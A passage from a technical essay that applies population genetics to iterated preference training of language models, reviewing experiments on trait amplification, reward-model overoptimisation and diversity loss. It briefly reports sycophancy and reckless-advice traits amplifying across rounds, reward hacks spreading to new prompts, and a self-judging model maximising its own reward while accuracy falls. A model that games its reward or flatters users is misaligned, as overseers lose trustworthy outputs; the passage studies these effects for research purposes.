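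Policy gradients benefit in the same way. The gradient for each feature here is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025, which doesn't depend on how rare the complete response is. But this holds only if the reward increases with every feature. If a response earns 1 only when all 100 features are present, as with a proof that a single mistake would invalidate, the gradient is again on the order of 10⁻³⁰.

Variety also lasts longer here, so reward can improve for many rounds before variety visibly declines. When rewards follow a normal distribution with variance σ², an ideal round raises their mean by bσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The 100 features approximate this at first, and the mean rises from 5 to about 5.25 in the first round. The variance then falls as more features become nearly universal, dropping from 0.25 to 0.01 after 46 rounds.

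Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, made an early attempt to apply this kind of genetics to generative models. They used the breeder's equation,

change in the mean = heritability × (mean of the selected parents − mean of the population),

where heritability is the share of a trait's variance that comes from genes whose effects add up. If a population averages 100, the selected parents average 110 and heritability is 0.4, the next generation averages 104. Yoon and colleagues suppose that selection keeps a fixed part of a normal distribution in each generation, and prove that the mean then keeps moving by a constant amount while the variance settles above zero. A lineage of models could thus deteriorate without ever losing its variety entirely.

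They assume that the genetic variance of each generation equals the whole variance of the selected parents, including the part that comes from the environment. Oddly, keeping the top half of the population then moves the mean faster in the long run than keeping the top 5%, by 0.36 against 0.31 environmental standard deviations per generation, because the stricter selection leaves so little variance for selection to act on.

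Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on its own images for six rounds. Each round started again from the initial model but trained on images from the previous round. They did not select images by reward. The guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text prompt steers the image, was the setting that mattered most. Low values made the images blurry over the rounds, and high values produced excessive detail and repeated patterns. They treated the amount of fine detail as the trait and modeled how it changed by equating a guidance scale of 7.5 with selecting the top 5%, 2.5 with a milder selection of half the images, and 1.0 with selecting the lowest 30%. The curves fit well, but this is weak evidence for the genetic mechanism because Yoon and colleagues chose these fractions to fit three short runs.

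Another result from the same experiments is harder to reconcile with the earlier theory. Even when real images made up 90% of the training data in every round, a standard measure of the distance between the generated images and the originals doubled over the six rounds. Linear mixing predicts a distribution that is at least 90% the same as the source, but this prediction assumes that the model reproduces its training mixture, and a guidance scale distorts the output every time the model generates images. An anchor therefore keeps each response's probability above a minimum only if the network reproduces its training mixture accurately.

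### Directed changes and blind mutation

Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and most of those that affect fitness are harmful. Selection then acts on the results. By contrast, a gradient step changes the weights based on the rewards of sampled responses, so the new responses that become likely tend to resemble ones that have already scored well.

The contrast is smaller for a whole population. In 1979, the biologist Russell Lande showed that the change in the means of several normally distributed traits equals their genetic covariances multiplied by the gradient of log mean fitness. These covariances act much like the products of gradients between responses in a network. A population therefore also climbs a gradient as long as it has inherited variation to select from, and blind mutation matters because it replenishes that variation.

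Gradient training can replenish variation in a directed way by generalizing from one response to others. The genetic formulas for how long a useful mutant takes to appear don't account for this, and they can be wrong in either direction. Training may quickly find a new combination of rewarded features, but it may also spread a reward hack to prompts where no one has sampled it.

The pull toward the initial model still does not depend on reward, so linear mixing can be compared to mutation regardless of how training generates new responses. The formulas for the critical anchor weight and the load, however, still require selection to multiply each response's odds by a fixed factor. Gradient training does this only when each round comes close to its ideal solution and the shared weights can represent that solution.

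## Do experiments on trained models match the predictions?

The experiments mostly agree with the predictions about direction, but few of them test the mechanism. The favoured trait usually grows stronger each round when preference training continues from the latest model, and usually doesn't when each round restarts from the initial model. But these experiments changed the starting weights and the reference together, and their rounds probably stopped far short of the ideal solution. None of them found a critical value of the anchor weight by varying it.

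### What the theory predicts

The earlier sections lead to four predictions that an experiment could check:

- With a moving reference and fixed rewards, the log-odds of a favoured response rise by the same amount in every round until it dominates.
- If each round restarts from the initial model and also uses it as the reference, the first round does all the work. Later rounds add nothing unless the rewards change.
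- A stronger anchor leaves more variety. Under linear mixing, a rare best response should go from rare to common as the anchor weight u falls below the critical weight.
- If a model imitates its own output without any selection, no trait gains on average. Traits only wander by chance, and they wander less when the samples are larger.

### Training a model toward its own latest output

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait grows when models learn from their predecessors. They first fine-tuned a seed model on a few examples of one of seven traits: mystical effusiveness ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, reckless advice ("misalignment") and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. They trained each later model on output from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions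 per trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if the score in round 4 or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The preferred answers always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, to imitate users who like each new version better than the original. In the continued version, each round started from the latest model and used it as the reference. The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Some runs went on until the trait reached an extreme.

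In the restarted version, each round started from the initial model and used it as the reference. The lucky and misanthropy scores stayed close to the initial model's. Roe and colleagues found one exception, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round. In that case, the score stopped rising after the second round.

These results look like a clean confirmation of the first two predictions, but the rewards were not fixed. Because the preferred answer comes from the latest model p_t and the rejected one from p0, the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices exactly, with the reward

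r(y) = log( p_t(y) / p0(y) ).

A response therefore earns more the more common it has already become. Let D_t again be the change in the log-odds between two responses since the initial model. An ideal round of DPO then gives

D_{t+1} = (1 + b) D_t when training continues, and

D_{t+1} = b D_t when it restarts.

Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, so b was between 2.5 and 40. At β = 0.1, an ideal round would multiply D by 11 in the continued version and by 10 in the restarted one. The theory of ideal rounds therefore predicts strong amplification in both versions, but Roe and colleagues observed it in only one.

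The likely reason is that the rounds were short. Each round after the first made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs in batches of two, which gives 20 to 80 updates. A restarted model can change only as much as those updates allow, whereas a continued model also keeps the changes from earlier rounds. This would also explain why the exceptional restarted runs levelled off after two rounds.

The experiment can't show whether the starting weights or the reference made the difference, because both changed together. In the ideal theory, only the reference matters. With so few updates, the starting weights probably matter more, since the reference has little effect on a model that is still close to it. One could separate the two effects by restarting the weights while keeping the latest model as the reference, or by continuing from the latest weights while keeping the original reference, but Roe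 and colleagues ran neither combination.

In a control without preferences, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained repeatedly on documents it had written, continuing from its latest weights each time, and no trait clearly grew. Continued training alone was therefore not enough to make a trait grow, which supports the idea that selection drives the growth. Another variant took the rejected answers from the model two rounds back instead of from the initial model, and the lucky trait still grew.

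Roe and colleagues measured variety by the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible choices a model has for each next token. It rose along with the lucky trait in most runs. This is compatible with selection, because a model that shows a trait half the time can be more varied than one that almost never shows it. In three runs, all with large datasets and a β of 0.025 or 0.05, the branching factor later fell sharply and the answers lost coherence. The theory would predict a collapse in these runs, since they were among those with the weakest penalties and the most updates.

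### Imitation without selection

In most of Roe and colleagues' runs, which involved no preferences, each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on chat answers or documents from the previous round's model. The chat experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the document experiments used four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of the 270 document runs amplified a trait. In the chat experiments, traits usually persisted or faded, and with enough data the bliss trait held steady for at least 20 rounds.

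This agrees with the prediction for training without selection. Sample size also mattered in the expected direction. Amplification appeared in runs with a few dozen examples per round, whereas bliss neither grew nor faded much with 250 or 1,000. If a trait is either present or absent in each answer and starts at 50%, drift over six rounds would typically shift its frequency by 21 percentage points with 30 examples per round, which is above the 15-point cutoff, but by only 4 points with 1,000.

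Drift doesn't fully explain these results, because it would strengthen traits about as often as it weakened them, and in these runs traits faded far more often than they grew. Each fresh copy learned its predecessor's habits incompletely, so some of the initial model's behavior returned every time. In that respect the restart did act as an anchor, and larger datasets weakened this effect by making the copies more accurate.

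Small increases in data could also change the networks' behavior abruptly. Increasing the number of hopeless examples for the seed model from 14 to 16 raised its score from just above 5 to above 40, and two more raised it above 80. A network that responds this abruptly will tend either to lose a trait or to adopt it completely. The hopelessness runs split in this way, with some reaching scores between 83 and 99 while runs with slightly different amounts of data fell back to the starting level. The Wright-Fisher model doesn't produce such a split, because in that model the next generation copies the sample in proportion.

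Amplification in the chat runs depended heavily on chance. When the runs that had amplified a trait were repeated with new random seeds, 43 of 170 repeats amplified it again with the original seed model, but only 1 of 170 did with a retrained seed model. The others often failed to amplify it because the retrained model had never picked up the trait.

### Restarting when the reward model also learns

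Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied a loop closer to ordinary practice. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main runs, learned from these comparisons, and a language model with 410 million parameters trained against the smaller reward model for 6,000 steps. The gold model also scored the results, which showed when a rising reward from the smaller model no longer meant better answers.

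In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200. In the last round, it stayed positive even past that point. By then, the small reward model's training data included answers like those the language model was producing, and its scores had moved closer to the gold model's. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. For most recipes, improvement slowed after about three rounds.

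With a fixed reference this plateau is what the theory predicts, since the gains should end when the reward model stops improving.

Restarting was also the most robust way to begin a round. The restarted runs improved in every round. Runs that instead continued from the latest model, with preference data sampled in the same way, overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, which left the model too little variety to learn from. However, restarting discards the language model's own progress, and they warn that this limits what further optimization could achieve.

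These results do not test the balance between selection and an anchor, because the KL penalty was almost zero. With β = 0.0001, b is 10,000, and a reward advantage of only 0.001 would multiply a response's odds by 22,000 in one ideal round. Even at a KL divergence of 200, the penalty subtracts only 0.02 from the reward. An ideal round would have collapsed the model onto the answers the small reward model scored highest, whether or not training restarted. The restarted models stayed near the initial one mostly because training was limited to 6,000 steps. The short rounds in the DPO experiment had a similar effect. Here too, the reference changed along with the starting weights.

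Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from an average of the previous round's starting and final weights. They call this linear interpolation toward initialisation, but it isn't an anchor in the sense used here, because only the first round starts from the initial model. If training adds the same change in every round, averaging keeps a fixed fraction of each change, so the total keeps growing, but more slowly than without averaging. In the experiment, the method improved steadily but could not recover badly overoptimized runs, and it had not caught up with restarting by the fourth round. It did noticeably better with a reward model of 160 million parameters.

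### Flipped labels and merged references

Fu and Xue provide the best evidence that selection accumulates under a moving reference, although they set out to test something else. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds of DPO at β = 0.1, and in each round they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. Swapping half the pairs removes the preference, and swapping more than half reverses it. The first four columns of the table show results for standard iterative DPO, and the last shows results for their own method. All figures are percentages, and the win rates are against the model before preference training.

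| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With correct labels, the win rate rises in every round. With half of the labels swapped it hardly moves, and with 70% swapped it falls further each round. These three results fit the selection equation, but the results with 10% and 30% swapped do not. Randomly swapping fewer than half of the labels weakens a preference without reversing it, so under the equation the win rate should have kept rising, but it peaked in the second round. Training on a limited number of noisy pairs evidently does harm that the equation leaves out.

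The merged reference combines the weights of all the models so far, including the one before preference training. If the combination is a plain average, and if averaging weights amounts to averaging log-probabilities, ideal rounds with fixed rewards change the log-odds after t rounds by

bΔ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

instead of by t bΔ. That is 1.8 times bΔ after 3 rounds and 5.2 times after 100. The sum has no upper limit, so training would still end on the reward maximizers, but very late. At b = 1, a response that starts at one in a million and has a reward advantage of 1 would need more than half a million rounds to reach a probability of one half, instead of 14. Collapse is not avoided altogether because the initial model's share of the average shrinks with every round.

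Merging should therefore slow the model's change whether the labels push it toward better or worse answers. It did reduce the damage when 70% of the labels were swapped. But with correct labels, the merged version improved faster than the standard one, which an anchor would not cause. Fu and Xue fitted the weights in their average to preference data, which probably acted as additional selection. With 10% of the labels swapped, a plain average reached 63.7% in the third round, compared with 59.7% for the standard method and 68.4% for the fitted average. They did not measure variety, so their results are not direct evidence of whether merging preserves it.

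### Entropy in long reinforcement learning runs

*Scaling Up RL* describes a prolonged training run at NVIDIA that combined a KL penalty with repeated resets of the reference model. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and used about 16,000 GPU hours over eight successive runs. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, the same as in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues.

In a separate comparison, entropy fell sharply early in GRPO training without a penalty and stayed low. Entropy fell less with the penalty, with a change to the clipping rule that lets unlikely tokens gain probability more quickly, or with a bonus that switches on when entropy gets too low. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the fall. NVIDIA's team chose to combine the penalty with the clipping change.

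This result agrees with the prediction that a stronger pull toward a reference preserves variety, but the experiment compared only two strengths, zero and 0.0001. It also did not isolate the effect of resets on entropy. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped suddenly, then recovered after a reset. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, and the team often changed something else at the same time, such as the training data, the reward or the number of samples per prompt. Huang and colleagues' theory of resets predicts higher rewards, not more variety among equally good answers, and the NVIDIA results are consistent with that.

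A much stronger penalty can stop learning. In *ARMOR*, which used the best model so far as the reference, training stagnated at a penalty coefficient of 1.

### Anchored Policy Optimization

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, argue that a KL penalty works against learning because it pulls a model back toward everything in the reference model, including its mistakes. Their method, APO, acts only on wrong answers. At each token, it lowers that token's probability and raises the total probability of the reference model's eight most likely tokens at that point, excluding the penalized token.

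They compared APO with plain GRPO, and with GRPO plus a KL penalty, on five sets of mathematics problems. In the table, the first number is the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and the second is the share solved in at least one of many attempts (256 attempts on three of the sets and 16 on the other two). The second number roughly measures variety, because it falls when a model stops trying approaches that sometimes work.

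| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4 / 71.9 | 42.7 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 72.9 | 43.6 / 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 50.7 / 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 18.8 / 55.1 | 25.1 / 43.8 | 22.0 / 47.0 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

The KL penalty lowered single-attempt accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three models. It raised the many-attempt score on two of them and lowered it on the third, so the results only partly support the prediction that stronger anchoring preserves variety. APO did better than plain GRPO on both measures for every model. With the Llama model on one problem set, average entropy per token was 0.485 under APO and 0.405 under GRPO. Even with APO, the Llama model's many-attempt score was 8 percentage points lower than before training.

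APO differs from both linear and geometric mixing. Its pull on each favoured token is proportional to that token's current probability, the same factor that slows ordinary policy gradients, so it barely raises a token that has nearly vanished. The pull also fades once the favoured tokens together have nearly all the probability, even if it is all on one token. The method keeps a model within what the reference would plausibly write but does not restore the reference's relative probabilities.

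Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the pull from 0 to 0.1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-attempt accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.7%, but the many-attempt score was slightly higher at 0.02 than at 0.1. They report no value at which behaviour changed abruptly. Since the pull is not an anchor weight, the theory does not predict where such a value would be.

### Diversity lost before preference training

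These experiments all start from an existing initial model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the whole post-training sequence in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. Their main measure of diversity was the average difference in meaning among 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 kinds of task. The "Think" line learned to reason step by step before answering, the "Instruct" line to answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" line went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in diversity as percentages of the base model's diversity before any post-training.

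| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss in both full lines came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without any selection by reward. The examples for Think came from only two other models, so a narrow source replaced much of what the base model could say. In genetics, this most closely resembles a founder effect, in which a few individuals start a new population that lacks most of the old one's variety.

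The initial model in this theory is the one that supervised fine-tuning produces. In the Think line, it had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and DPO and reinforcement learning together did not reduce that further. In the Instruct line, it had 62%, and preference training reduced that to 34%, a loss of almost half. An anchor could have prevented some of the loss from preference training but none of the loss from supervised fine-tuning, because it can only restore what the initial model still does. Attributing the whole difference between a finished model and its base model to preference training therefore overestimates the effect of selection.

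The two lines are hard to compare directly because the Instruct line's supervised stage started from the Think model after that model's own supervised stage, not from the base model. The Instruct line's 38% loss is therefore a partial recovery from 62%. This recovery suggests that a broader set of examples can restore variety, though the result does not separate the effect of broader examples from that of further training.

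An RL-Zero model kept 93% of its diversity even though reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 used no KL penalty. This is weaker evidence against collapse than it seems, because selection can remove variety only by changing what the model does, and training hardly changed the RL-Zero models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They answered 50 to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model.

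Karouzos and colleagues also separated the diversity a model loses when wrong answers are removed from the diversity it loses when its correct answers become more alike. Ideal rounds with right-or-wrong rewards should cause only the first kind of loss. On three sets of maths problems, narrowing among correct answers made up 57 to 64% of the total loss. It made up less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 83% on a test of following instructions. These figures cover all the training stages together, so imitation probably caused much of the narrowing. But the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributed too. This fits the earlier finding that small gradient steps favour whichever correct answer is already common.

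### Has anyone measured a threshold?

An experiment that tests the balance between selection and mutation would need fixed rewards, an anchor tested at several known weights, and enough rounds for the model to settle. None of the training experiments in this section meets all three conditions. Fu and Xue's experiment with swapped labels does test selection under a moving reference, and the DPO runs by Roe and colleagues show that preferences drive continued growth. The evidence from restarts, KL penalties and APO is only consistent with the idea that a pull toward an earlier model limits change.

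Other work comes close. Chen and colleagues varied the anchor weight in a simulation with HelpSteer ratings, but did not train a network. Gilestro trained networks and varied the amount of real data, but did not include selection. Wei and colleagues used both selection and an anchor in their image generator. An anchor weight of 0.9 kept the classes balanced and a weight of zero did not, but these two weights are too far apart to locate a threshold.

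Trained models can change abruptly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model judges its own answers. Above a certain number of training problems, the model gave every problem the same answer, and the reward it gave itself reached its maximum while accuracy fell to chance. The probability of this collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems increased by a factor of a few, and near the threshold identical settings could lead to either outcome. The threshold depended on how strongly the problems influenced one another and on how confident the model was at the start. Kingman's critical weight does not apply here, because anchor weight played no part in the threshold and the reward changed as the model did.

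*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) comes closest to the missing measurement. It studies self-consistency training, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself. An added term pulled the model toward a blurred copy of its own previous distribution, in which each action shares some probability with its neighbours. The experiments increased the strength of this term in small steps over several hundred runs to find the smallest strength at which fewer than half of the cases collapsed, then compared this threshold with a value predicted without fitted parameters. The threshold hardly depended on the learning rate when the term was part of the loss, but was proportional to it when the term had a separate gradient step. The blurring resembles biological mutation more closely than an anchor does, but it has no link to the initial model, so its threshold is not a critical anchor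 weight either.

The missing experiment could be small. Suppose a model gives short answers to one prompt, its best answer starts with a share of 1 in 1,000 and earns a reward 1 higher than every other answer, and b is 1. The theory then predicts the following final shares for the best answer.

| Anchor weight u | Linear mixing | Geometric mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.7% |
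| 0.25 | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 96% |

The critical weight for linear mixing is 0.63, between the weights in the first two rows. About 30 rounds would bring each run within a few percentage points of its final share, and 20,000 samples per round would include about 20 copies of the best answer at the start. At a weight of 0.5 or 0.25, the two rules' predictions differ enough that even a rough measurement could distinguish them, provided that training in each round runs long enough to come close to that round's ideal solution.
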